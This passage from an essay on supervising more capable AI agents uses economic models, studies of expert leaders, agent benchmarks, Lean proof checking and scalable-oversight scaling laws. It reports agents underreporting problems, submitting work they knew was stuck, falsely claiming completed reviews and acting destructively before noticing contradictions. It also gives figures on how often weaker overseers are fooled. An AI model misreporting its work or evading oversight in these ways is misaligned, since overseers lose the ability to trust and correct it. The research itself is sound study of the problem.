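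The manager understands each report badly. She takes the three figures to be a gain of $8,000, a loss of $14,000 and a loss of $3,000. Each is off by $4,000 or $5,000, and on any single part she should defer to its agent. But her figures add up to a loss of $9,000, so she correctly turns the project down.

She won't always be this lucky. Over many such decisions, the gain averages about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the decision-maker's estimate, which gives the following figures.

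| Who decides | Average gain per decision |
|---|---|
| One of the three specialists | $4,000 |
| The manager, with as much noise as signal (*v* = 1) | $4,900 |
| The manager, with twice as much noise (*v* = 2) | $4,000 |
| The manager, with four times as much noise (*v* = 4) | $3,100 |
| Someone who understands all three reports perfectly | $6,900 |

An intermediary can help the manager understand the specialists' reports. In the draft, the size of the errors in a report depends on how much broader the receiver's knowledge is than the sender's. If it grows with the square of that difference, passing the reports through people who each know two of the three fields halves the errors. In the case where *v* was 1, *v* falls to ¼ and the average gain rises to $6,200. If the errors grow only in proportion to the difference, or more slowly, intermediaries don't help and the specialists should report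 directly to the manager.

The orchestrator in a multi-agent system looks like a natural intermediary, but it may also be able to replace the manager. Ferreira and Sah attribute the trade-off between breadth and depth to the limits of human cognition, since nobody has time to learn everything thoroughly. An AI model trained on many fields at once may not face the same trade-off. Under Ferreira and Sah's model, an orchestrator that understands all three reports better than the manager does should make the decision, at least as long as its goals match hers.

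The manager regains an advantage if part of the decision depends on something only she knows, such as how her patients react to phone calls. Suppose, going slightly beyond the model, that this is a fourth part of the project, as uncertain as the others, and that she cannot easily explain it to the orchestrator. Even if the orchestrator understands the other three parts perfectly, she now makes better decisions than it does as long as *v* is below ½. If the orchestrator tells her the total for the three parts and she adds the fourth, the average gain is $8,000, the highest of all. She doesn't need to understand any of the three fields for this, but she does need the orchestrator to report the total honestly and correctly.

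### Evidence from human managers

People who reach the top of organizations tend to have broad experience. In a survey of Stanford business school alumni by the economist Edward Lazear, 18% of those with at least 15 years of work experience and five or more past roles had become top executives, compared with 2% of those with the same minimum experience and two or fewer roles (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2010). Custódio, Ferreira and Matos (2012), in *Generalists versus Specialists*, found that chief executives of large American companies with more general skills earned 19% more than specialists between 1993 and 2007. These figures are weak evidence that breadth makes anyone a better manager, because successful people may collect more roles by being promoted more often, and pay is not the same as performance.

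*Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011) gives more direct evidence on whether leaders do better if they know their organization's core work. It covers the chief executives of the 100 highest-ranked American hospitals in each of three specialties (cancer, digestive disorders and heart care). Fewer than 4% of all American hospitals had a doctor in charge, but 51 of the top 100 for cancer did. Within the top 100, hospitals led by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point quality scale, or about two thirds of a standard deviation.

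Goodall herself points out that this does not establish that doctors lead better. The best hospitals may seek doctors as leaders, and doctors may prefer the best hospitals. The quality score also includes a survey of physicians about hospitals' reputations, which could favour hospitals that doctors run. The American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons' *Physician-Led Orthopaedic Hospitals Score Higher on Quality Rankings* reports a similar result for the top 200 orthopaedic hospitals, but it uses the same magazine's rankings, so it adds little.

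The advantage disappears with a different measure. *Do Hospitals Led by Physician CEOs Have Better Leapfrog Scores?* (See, Shreve and colleagues, 2021) compared the patient safety grades of 1,926 American hospitals, 139 of them led by doctors. After controlling for size and region, it found no association between the grade and having a doctor in charge. Doctors might improve aspects of care that a safety grade doesn't measure, but Goodall's result may also come from which hospitals hire doctors to lead them.

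Basketball gives a cleaner test, because teams change coaches often and their results are public. Goodall, Kahn and Oswald (2011), in *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, followed 68 NBA head coaches over seven seasons. Teams won 53.3% of their games under coaches who had been all-star players, 48.8% under other former NBA players and 44.5% under coaches who had never played in the NBA. The difference between the highest and lowest groups is about seven wins over an 82-game season.

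Selection could explain this too, if former stars get jobs with richer teams. Goodall and colleagues controlled for each team's spending on players and for lasting differences between teams, and the relationship held. When a new coach arrived, the share of games won rose by 3 to 3.5 percentage points under former NBA players and fell by 2.2 points under coaches who had not played in the league. To account for how coaches and teams are matched, they also used facts such as a coach's height, playing position and home state to predict which teams hired which kind of coach. This method is less convincing, because a player's position may itself prepare him for coaching. A guard, for example, often directs the play.

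NBA coaches who never played in the league won fewer games than former players did, and the way coaches are selected might even hide some of the benefit of having played. A non-player who gets the job has probably impressed somebody in other ways, which we would expect to make him a better coach than the average former player.

Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue found opposing evidence among salespeople at American firms. Their paper, *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), is named for the idea that organizations promote people for doing their present job well until they reach a job they do badly. The firms were more likely to promote their best sellers, but among those promoted, better sellers made worse managers, as measured by their subordinates' sales.

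The firm's own promotion choices can produce this pattern even if skill at selling doesn't make someone a bad manager. Suppose that employees score from 0 to 10 for selling and for leading, that the two scores are unrelated, and that the firm promotes anyone whose scores add up to 12 or more. Someone with 10 for selling needs only 2 for leading, while someone with 4 for selling needs at least 8. If every score is equally common, the promoted employees with 10 for selling average 6 for leading, and those with 4 average 9. Among the managers, better sellers therefore seem to be worse leaders, although the two skills are unrelated in the workforce as a whole. The finding is a good reason for firms to give sales figures less weight in promotions, but not to prefer managers who cannot sell.

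The results for coaches and sales managers can therefore both be true. All the sales managers had done the job, so that study compares people who know the work with people who know it even better. The hospital studies compare people with the core training and people without it. The basketball data include both comparisons, and having played in the NBA at all seems to matter more than having been a star. Former all-stars won more games than other former players, but the two groups did about equally well in the playoffs, where both did much better than non-players. This would fit a rule that a leader needs a certain amount of knowledge of the core work, after which other abilities matter more.

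How much a manager needs to know also depends on the job. Goodall and colleagues cite a study of the college coach Pat Summitt, in which 48% of her 3,296 recorded actions were instruction. Someone who spends about half her time teaching the work needs to know it very well. A sales manager who mostly assigns territories and sets targets may need to know much less.

Artz, Goodall and Oswald (2017), in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being*, come closest to separating the ability to do the workers' job from the ability to supervise it. In a survey of about 1,600 British workers, they compared job satisfaction with answers to the question "Could your supervisor do your job if you were away?" Workers who said this was very true were about 0.4 points more satisfied, on a seven-point scale, than those who said it was not true at all. The survey also asked whether the supervisor knew his or her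 own job well, and the difference on that question was about 0.9 points. When Artz and colleagues included both questions in the same analysis, the difference for being able to do the worker's job shrank to less than 0.2 points, while the difference for supervisors knowing their own job remained above 0.8.

Cheerful workers may rate both their jobs and their bosses highly. Artz and colleagues tested for this in American data on the same people over several years. Even among workers who stayed in the same job at the same workplace, satisfaction rose when they rated their supervisor as more competent, although the effect was smaller. A passing good mood could still affect both ratings. Job satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether the supervisor catches mistakes, which matters more when the workers are AI agents.

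This evidence doesn't fit a single scale very well. An NBA coach in his fifties is a much worse player than anyone on his team, yet his knowledge of the game still seems to help them win. He can still judge and teach, though he can no longer play. But he could once do all three, while the clinic manager has never written a program. She may still be an expert leader as these studies define one. A doctor who runs a hospital depends on accountants, engineers and specialists in fields other than her own, and Goodall counted her as an expert because she knew medicine. By that standard, the manager could be an expert in running clinics and still have no idea whether the prediction program works.

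## Will agents say when a problem is beyond them?

Exception handling works only if workers recognize problems that are beyond them and refer them to their supervisor. The clinic manager's record-cleaning agent might stay silent because it doesn't know the work is beyond it, in which case it needs a better sense of its own limits. It might also notice the trouble and hand in the work without mentioning it, in which case it needs a reason to speak up.

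### Why silence looks like efficiency

In the worked example of Garicano's model, 43% of problems are beyond the workers, who refer all of them to a manager. Suppose the workers recognize only 70% of these and give wrong answers to the rest. The manager then receives about 30% of all problems, and workers answer about 13% wrongly without her knowing. Since she has fewer questions to answer, her span of control appears to rise from 11.6 workers to 16.6.

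| Share of too-hard problems that workers recognize | Problems referred | Jobs that fail silently | Errors among jobs that workers report as solved | Apparent span of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 11.6 |
| 90% | 39% | 4% | 7% | 12.9 |
| 70% | 30% | 13% | 18% | 16.6 |
| 50% | 22% | 22% | 27% | 23.2 |
| 30% | 13% | 30% | 35% | 38.7 |

This is under-referral, and it improves both of the figures a manager can easily see, the number of questions and the span. Over-referral makes them worse. If workers refer everything that is beyond them and also a fifth of the problems they could have solved, nothing fails silently, but the span falls to 9.2. A company that chose its agents by how rarely they interrupt people would therefore favour agents that fail silently. A referral rate of 30% could come from workers who can solve 70% of their problems and refer the rest, or from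 workers who can solve 57% and refer only some of the rest. To tell which, someone has to inspect jobs that the workers report as solved, for instance a random sample.

### Private diagnosis

Workers in Garicano's model have no reason to hide a problem, because everyone shares a goal. *Referrals* (Garicano and Santos, 2004) drops the assumption of a shared goal. In its model, only the person who examines a problem learns what it is worth. For example, a lawyer who interviews an injured client finds out how strong the claim is, and a colleague who takes over the case has to rely on the lawyer's word.

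In the model, the output from a case is the lawyer's skill times the lawyer's effort times the value of the case. Because these multiply, skill makes the most difference on valuable cases, so a less skilled lawyer should keep the less valuable cases and refer the more valuable ones to a more skilled lawyer. Nobody else can see how hard a lawyer works on a case.

Suppose a small case brings in $10,000 if a junior lawyer handles it and $11,000 if a trial specialist does. A large case brings in $40,000 with the junior and $100,000 with the specialist, who could earn $20,000 by spending the same time on other work.

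Proposition 1 of the paper concerns referrals at a price that does not depend on the value of the case. Such a price can work if the specialist sees the cases first. She can sell small cases, which are not worth her time, to the junior for $5,000 each, and each brings him $10,000. She would never sell a large case for so little.

If the junior sees the cases first, no fixed price works. He gives up a large case only for $40,000 or more, but at that price he would also hand over the small ones (over-referral). When three quarters of the cases are small, the average case brings the specialist about $33,000, so she refuses to pay $40,000. The junior then keeps every case, including the large ones he handles badly (under-referral).

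Sharing the income from a case can fix this. If the specialist pays the junior 45% of whatever a case brings in, he expects $45,000 from referring a large case and only $4,950 from referring a small one, so he refers the large cases and keeps the small ones. But the specialist now keeps only 55 cents of each extra dollar she earns, so she has less reason to work hard. If the large case brings in only $80,000 as a result, the junior's share is $36,000, and he earns more by keeping the case. Garicano and Santos show that this conflict grows with the value of the case, until lawyers stop referring the cases that most need a specialist.

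Partnerships reduce the problem by settling in advance who handles which cases and how to divide all the income, including income from cases a partner keeps, but partners then work less hard on the cases they keep. Garicano and Santos illustrate this trade-off with the accounting firm Andersen, whose auditors often came across consulting work. At first the auditors and consultants shared all income equally, so the auditors readily passed this work on, but the consultants had little incentive to work hard. From 1988 the more profitable side gave the other only 15% of its income. The auditors began to keep consulting jobs, and ten years later the consultants went to arbitration to split the firm.

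### A stronger agent and a weaker overseer

In the favourable half of Proposition 1, the more skilled party makes the diagnosis, and the specialist passes down work that is not worth her time. An AI agent that programs better than its overseer is also the more skilled party making the diagnosis, but it refers work for different reasons. The clinic manager's agents have no reason to send her their easier programming. They need her permission to connect to the live booking system, or her knowledge of what the clinics want.

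The overseer is more skilled than the agent on questions of this kind, so the agent is in the position of the junior lawyer, and the cases it should give up may be those with the most at stake. Asking for permission is also risky for an agent trying to finish its task, because the overseer may refuse. Garicano and Santos do not consider such an arrangement, so this is an inference from their model, not one of its results.

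They find that specialists whose skills do not overlap at all refer cases to each other without difficulty. A family lawyer who cannot handle a corporate merger loses nothing by referring it to someone else. Language models are seldom in this position, because they can produce something that looks like an answer to almost any question. An agent earns no fees, but its training reward is a rough equivalent. If training rewards plausible answers, an agent gains by keeping problems it cannot solve.

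### When to answer and when to defer

Machine learning has its own version of the referral problem, in which a program must either answer or defer to someone else. Chow's rule, from 1970, sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and the penalty for deferring at a fixed amount *c*. The program should answer only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − *c*, so if the penalty for deferring is 0.1, it needs to be at least 90% sure. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) notes that this is a special case that assumes whoever receives the question always gets it right.

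In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) consider an expert who can be wrong. If asking the expert carries no penalty, the program should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the program to be right on that case. If asking carries a penalty *c*, the program should defer only when its confidence is below the expert's accuracy on that case minus *c*.

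This means an agent has to know a weaker overseer's limits as well as its own when it decides whether to refer a problem to her. If it is 70% sure how to fill a gap in the clinics' data and the manager would be right half the time, it should not leave the choice to her. But it should ask her whether patients will welcome a call at seven in the morning, even if it is 90% sure they will, when she would be right 98% of the time and the penalty for asking is 0.05. The gap in the data is still worth raising if she can send the question to a statistician who would be right 95% of the time, since she only needs to know whom to call.

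### Do agents know their limits?

An agent can follow such a rule only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning that it succeeds at about 80% of the jobs it gives an 80% chance of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. After each attempt, a second agent built on the same model reviewed the work and estimated the chance that it was correct. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but the actual success rate was 35%. The average estimate was 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded 22% of the time, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded 27% of the time.

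An overseer could correct for steady overconfidence by lowering every estimate, but poor ranking is harder to correct. Given one successful attempt and one failure, the reviewers rated the success higher only 51 to 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Estimates made during a task tended to fall as the work went on, but by about as much before a success as before a failure. An agent that called the manager whenever its confidence dropped would mostly waste her time. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made the estimates more realistic, though for GPT it just lowered them all by a similar amount.

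In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, chosen so that each model could complete about half of them. Every model overestimated its chances of success. Given those estimates, the models' decisions were roughly rational, and they were willing to decline work they expected to fail at. Some, including several Claude Sonnet models, learned from their losses to accept fewer contracts, but they hardly got better at telling which ones they could complete.

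The difference between not knowing that a problem is too hard and not saying so may be less clear for a model than for a person. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) found that the internal activations of three fairly small models predicted task success better than measures based on their output did. A model's activations can therefore contain signs of failure that its report omits. An overseer with access to the activations could use those signs as a warning even if she couldn't do the task herself.

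### Do they ask?

Agents may also lack information that only a person can supply. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took software and database tasks and removed three to five necessary details from each or made them vague, such as how short a "quick" pit stop has to be. The agents could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the missing details. With full information, the four models tested solved 75 to 89% of tasks within three tries, but they solved 4 to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask.

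Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing details in the database tasks and 35% in the software tasks, while GPT-5.4 asked about 23% and 27%. All four rates are below the 70% in the worked example. The comparison is loose, because Trinh and colleagues chose details that an agent could neither look up nor guess. But an agent most needs someone like the clinic manager for details of this kind.

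The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing and went ahead on wrong assumptions, while Claude often noticed. In 45% of what Trinh and colleagues classed as Claude's alignment failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. A better sense of its limits would not have helped in those cases.

Sometimes an agent should stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. Across 17 models, agents acted correctly on 81% of the tasks they should have carried out, and held back correctly on 59% of the others. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In tasks where the reason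 to stop emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures came after it had appeared in a tool's output, though the agent may not have recognized what it meant.

Agents that completed tasks well were not reliably better at stopping, and they were no more cautious when a task involved changing something than when it only required a report. A manager about to give agents access to a live booking system should therefore not assume that the higher stakes will make them more careful.

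### What they report when they finish

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared agents' reports with records of what the agents had done. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, all small enough for the model to take in at once. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent saw none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. The agent claimed its review was complete in just over half of these runs, did not mention the gap in more than a quarter, and admitted it in only a fifth.

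Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. More capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews. The agents had a record of which files they had opened, so it seems more likely that they failed to disclose the gaps than that they were unaware of them, though an agent can also lose track of what it has done.

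Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out this behaviour, and other work finds lower rates. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, agents in three set-ups claimed success on 15%, 34% and 27% of their failed attempts. Some failed attempts ended before the agent could make a claim, so these figures may understate the problem.

False reports also occur in ordinary use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to check item by item that a feature worked. The agent reported all ten items complete, but the feature then failed because the database lacked a column. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) finds that 69% of the unfaithful claims it collected overstated the agent's success. In one case, the task required the same database indexes in three situations. The agent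 announced that everything was complete after two tests passed, but under one condition the program stopped before checking the indexes. The false report may well have been unintentional.

Admissions of failure seem much more trustworthy than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests agents that build other agents, the records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. An overseer can therefore usually believe an agent that says it is stuck. She can also check some claims of completion without understanding the work. A log, for example, shows whether the testing agent ran all the tests, though not whether they were the right ones.

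### What training does to the willingness to defer

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who isn't sure should guess. Nine of the ten widely used language model tests the paper examined are marked this way. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. If *t* is 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model does better by saying it doesn't know, which scores 0.

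Training can reward deferral directly, but the obvious method is unreliable. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a program 1 point for solving a maze, nothing for failing and some credit for going to a safe square instead. In principle, the program should go to the safe square whenever its chance of solving the maze is lower than the credit. Under standard training, it almost never went to the safe square when the credit was 0.1, but soon went there every time when the credit was 0.3 or more. A program that nearly always defers has too few successes to learn from.

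Their alternative rewards the logarithms of two probabilities, that of succeeding and that of avoiding an error. The logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, so the program always has a strong incentive to keep trying. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, this reward reduced a small language model's wrong answers from 79% to 9%, and its right answers by only 3 percentage points. The model must therefore have declined at least 73% of the problems. This is a great improvement if someone else can solve them, but the reward for deferring is the same for every problem, so the model learns nothing about which ones its overseer could solve.

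Trinh and colleagues trained a model by giving it 0.3 points for each question about a missing detail, deducting 0.1 for each useless question, and adding a final reward for the share of missing details it found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that rewarding an agent for accurate confidence taught it to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail, without making it worse at the tasks. The agent did not learn to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail.

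Results from commercial models are less encouraging. According to Smyth and colleagues, when OpenAI's o3 model made false claims, the company responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Its later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports of 94% of the reviews they left incomplete, although they might have done worse without such training.

All these methods need a marker who can tell whether the agent succeeded or what it should have asked. A mathematics competition has an answer key, but the clinics may not know for months whether their prediction program works. A marker who cannot tell finished work from work that only looks finished will reward both. Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents may have learned to overclaim in this way, though they did not test the idea.

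## Is judging work easier than doing it?

A manager who can't do her agents' work, or solve the cases they can't, might still be able to tell whether the result is good. Checking often takes much less skill than doing. Almost anyone can check a completed sudoku, including people who couldn't have solved it. But some work is hard to judge even after the outcome is known. For example, a patient who recovers after an operation may never find out whether she needed it.

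Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which a buyer cannot judge even after using them. A mechanic's advice to replace a gearbox is an example, because even if the car runs well afterwards, the owner can't tell whether a much cheaper repair would have worked just as well.

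The clinic manager's project includes all three.

| What the agents deliver | When its quality shows | What the manager can see |
|---|---|---|
| A list of tomorrow's appointments | At once | Whether it matches the booking system |
| The prediction program | After months of use | Whether the patients it skips turn up |
| A summary of research on missed appointments | Perhaps never | A readable text, but not the studies it misread or left out |

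The manager can sometimes find out sooner how good the work is. The clinics already have records of who missed appointments last year. If she keeps one month of those records from the agents and then runs the program on them, she can find out in an afternoon how often it picks the right patients. She doesn't need statistics to understand the result, but she does need to know that a program can do well on cases its builders have used and badly on new ones, which is why the agents must not see those records. She also can't learn from this test whether a phone call makes these patients come.

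### Protections for a client who cannot judge

Models of credence goods assume that an expert knows what the client needs and the client does not. Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer's survey *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) describes how the expert can exploit this by doing too little, doing too much, or charging for work he never did. The client can still protect herself, depending on what she can observe.

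Suppose a small repair costs a mechanic $100 and a large one, which fixes any fault, costs him $400. If he charges $150 and $600, he earns $50 on a small repair and $200 on a large one, so he recommends the large one to everybody. If he charges $180 and $480, he earns $80 either way and has no reason to mislead anyone. The client needs to know roughly what each repair costs him and be able to see which one he carried out, but she doesn't need to understand gearboxes.

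If the client cannot see which repair the mechanic did, a guarantee can protect her instead. He charges a fixed price whatever the fault, and must repair the car at his own expense if it breaks down again, so he gains nothing by doing unnecessary work and loses money by doing too little. The client only has to recognize whether the car runs. She can also pay for a diagnosis at a garage that will not get the repair job.

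In theory, either liability for poor work or the ability to see what the expert did is enough to make the market work well. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested this in a large laboratory experiment, published in 2011, in which participants played buyers and sellers. Liability made a great difference, but letting buyers see which treatment they had received had little effect, as did sellers' reputations. Competition lowered prices but made the market more efficient only when sellers were liable.

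These results suggest that the clinic manager should worry less about watching the agents and more about who pays if the program fails. A supplier that charges for the computing its agents use earns more when they do unnecessary work. A fixed fee with a guarantee removes that incentive. The agents cannot pay damages, so the guarantee has to bind the supplier.

A guarantee protects her only against failures that somebody eventually notices, so it does little for the research summary. These models also assume that the expert knows the right answer and might hide it. Equal profit margins do nothing about an agent that misreads a column of dates in good faith, though a guarantee at least gives the supplier a reason to look for such mistakes.

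### A proof that a machine can check

In one case from mathematics, the overseer hardly needs to trust the expert. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

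A checker of this kind could never have found the proof. It applies a fixed set of logical rules to check whether each step follows from earlier ones. Its weakness is that a bug could let a false step through. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which led people to worry that an agent might exploit one instead of proving what they had asked for. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to, but nevertheless wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own reliability.

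A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result on four grounds:

1. The formal statement is a correct statement of the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output file.
3. The code proves that exact statement, which two independent tools confirmed.
4. The proof is valid, according to several checkers written by different people in different programming languages.

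The last three checks take computing power and care, but no number theory. Sutherland ran checks with the coding agent Claude Code. Others don't have to trust the agent's results, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks.

Only the first check requires someone to understand the mathematics. Experts had already done that check for the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement was part of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics that specialists review.

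### Somebody still has to read the statement

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, shows how a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The post gives a short piece of Lean code that seems to state this but applies to all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any attempted proof.

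That mistake wastes time but misleads nobody. Making a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had required *n* to be greater than 2 and less than 3, no whole number would qualify. The theorem would then be true only because it covered no numbers, and Lean would correctly accept a very short proof.

A reader may have to read a great deal of code to rule this out. Xena reports that a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. In a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions that matter are in about 5,600 lines, from a library that an AI system generated. The post's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, which fit into none of the classification's general families. The best evidence that the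 definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition could easily have made the theorem false. But this is much weaker evidence against a definition that makes the theorem too easy to prove.

A client can also go wrong by not reading the statement at all. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, Xena counts around 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main result, but anyone who assumed it did would have been wrong about roughly one theorem in eight.

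Manuscripts without Lean code, which a proof checker can verify, depend on careful readers. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. A proof checker would have stopped at the error because the next step would not have followed, but a human reader can easily miss a minus sign. In the First Proof challenge, a set of ten research problems, OpenAI was confident in a solution that experts later judged incorrect, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

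Machine checking therefore greatly reduces the competence an overseer needs, but she still has to know whether the statement being proved means what she wanted. Suppose the clinic manager's agents could prove that their program meets its specification, which is to flag the fifty patients most likely to miss an appointment. The specification has to settle whether a patient who cancels an hour beforehand has missed it. The manager knows the answer better than any programmer, but she couldn't read the formal specification to check that it uses her definition. She would need someone who can read it to explain it to her accurately. A proof also can't establish how her patients will behave.

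### When the agent tries to get past its overseer

A proof checker is also unusual in that nobody can persuade it of anything. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied overseers that can be fooled. They had language models play games in which one side tries to fool the other, and used the results to estimate how the success of oversight depends on the capability gap between the two sides.

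Each model gets two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as the agent being overseen. The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is *O* and the agent's is *A*, then:

Probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*A* − *O*)/400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If she is 400 points behind, she wins 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, of the time.

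A gap in general ability does not always produce an equal gap in a particular game. Engels and colleagues model a player's rating in a game as a line with a plateau at each end. On the lower plateau, the player has too little general ability to really play, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, the rating rises steadily with general ability until the player has mastered the game, and further ability no longer raises it.

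"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" predicts that as a model's general intelligence increases, its skill at a task stays flat at first, then rises, then levels off at an upper plateau. The paper tests this with a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. Whoever starts can always win by bringing the total to 1, then 6, 11, 16 and 21. Once a player knows this, even a far more intelligent opponent has no advantage. The models' ratings roughly followed the predicted shape. Such tasks are ideal for an overseer, because a weaker overseer that has reached the upper plateau is as good as a stronger one.

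Between the plateaus, the result depends on the slopes, meaning how many points each side's rating in the game rises for each point of general ability. If both slopes are 1 and neither side has a head start, an overseer 400 points below the agent in general ability is also 400 points below it in the game, and she wins 9% of the time. If both slopes are ½, she is 200 points below it in the game and wins 24% of the time.

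| Game | How ratings change with general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a debate | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Finding a hidden opponent in a group | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Reviewing programs for hidden flaws | Both improve, agents faster | 10.0% |
| Containing an AI system in a simulation | Overseers improve, agents stay nearly level | 9.4% |

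Debate's much higher win rate at this gap is barely better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random wins 50% of the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. The percentages are calculated from the fitted lines, not counted from games played at a 400-point gap.

The slopes are more informative than the percentages. Debaters' ratings stay level because two equally able models argue against each other, so a gain in persuasiveness helps both sides. In the reviewing game, stronger agents won more often mainly because their altered programs were more likely to work as intended. When the programs worked, reviewers caught stronger agents about as often as weaker ones. The steep slope in this game therefore reflects programming skill more than skill at deception.

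However, oversight can fail even when extra ability helps overseers more than agents. In the simulation, extra ability hardly helps agents, but oversight still fails about nine times in ten, presumably because the agents start with a large advantage.

Engels and colleagues also consider a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one that is stronger still. Every step has to succeed. If both slopes are 1 and the task favours neither side when they are equally able, splitting a 400-point gap into two steps of 200 lowers the chance of success, because each step succeeds 24% of the time and both succeed only about 6% of the time. If the task instead favours the overseer by 600 points, splitting the gap raises the chance of success from 76% to 83%. With equal slopes, a chain can therefore help only if checking was already the easier job.

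The models in these games are now old, and they acted as opponents because they were instructed to. Nothing suggests that the clinic manager's agents are trying to fool her, so her chance of noticing an honest mistake is probably higher than 9%.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Using debate for oversight rests on the idea that a false claim is harder to defend than to attack, so a judge can learn which of two experts is right without being an expert herself. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% when unaided to 88%, and that of weaker AI judges from 48% to 76%. The questions were about a story that the debaters could quote from but the judges could not see, so the judges lacked information rather than skill. The clinic manager has the opposite problem, since she can open the program's code but cannot understand it. In the same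 year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics and programming. In these subjects, they found that debate had smaller advantages over consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer.

In weak-to-strong training, another early approach, a weaker model labels examples and a stronger model learns from the labels, so no judge has to rule on the stronger model's individual answers. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023. GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The stronger model outperformed the weaker one because it already had much of the relevant knowledge and did not simply copy the weaker model's mistakes. If the weaker model is right 60% of the time, and the stronger one reaches 75% when correct labels would have brought it to 90%, the training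 has recovered half of the 30-point difference. The experimenters could measure this because they had the correct labels, but an overseer without them would not know how much of the difference her training had recovered.

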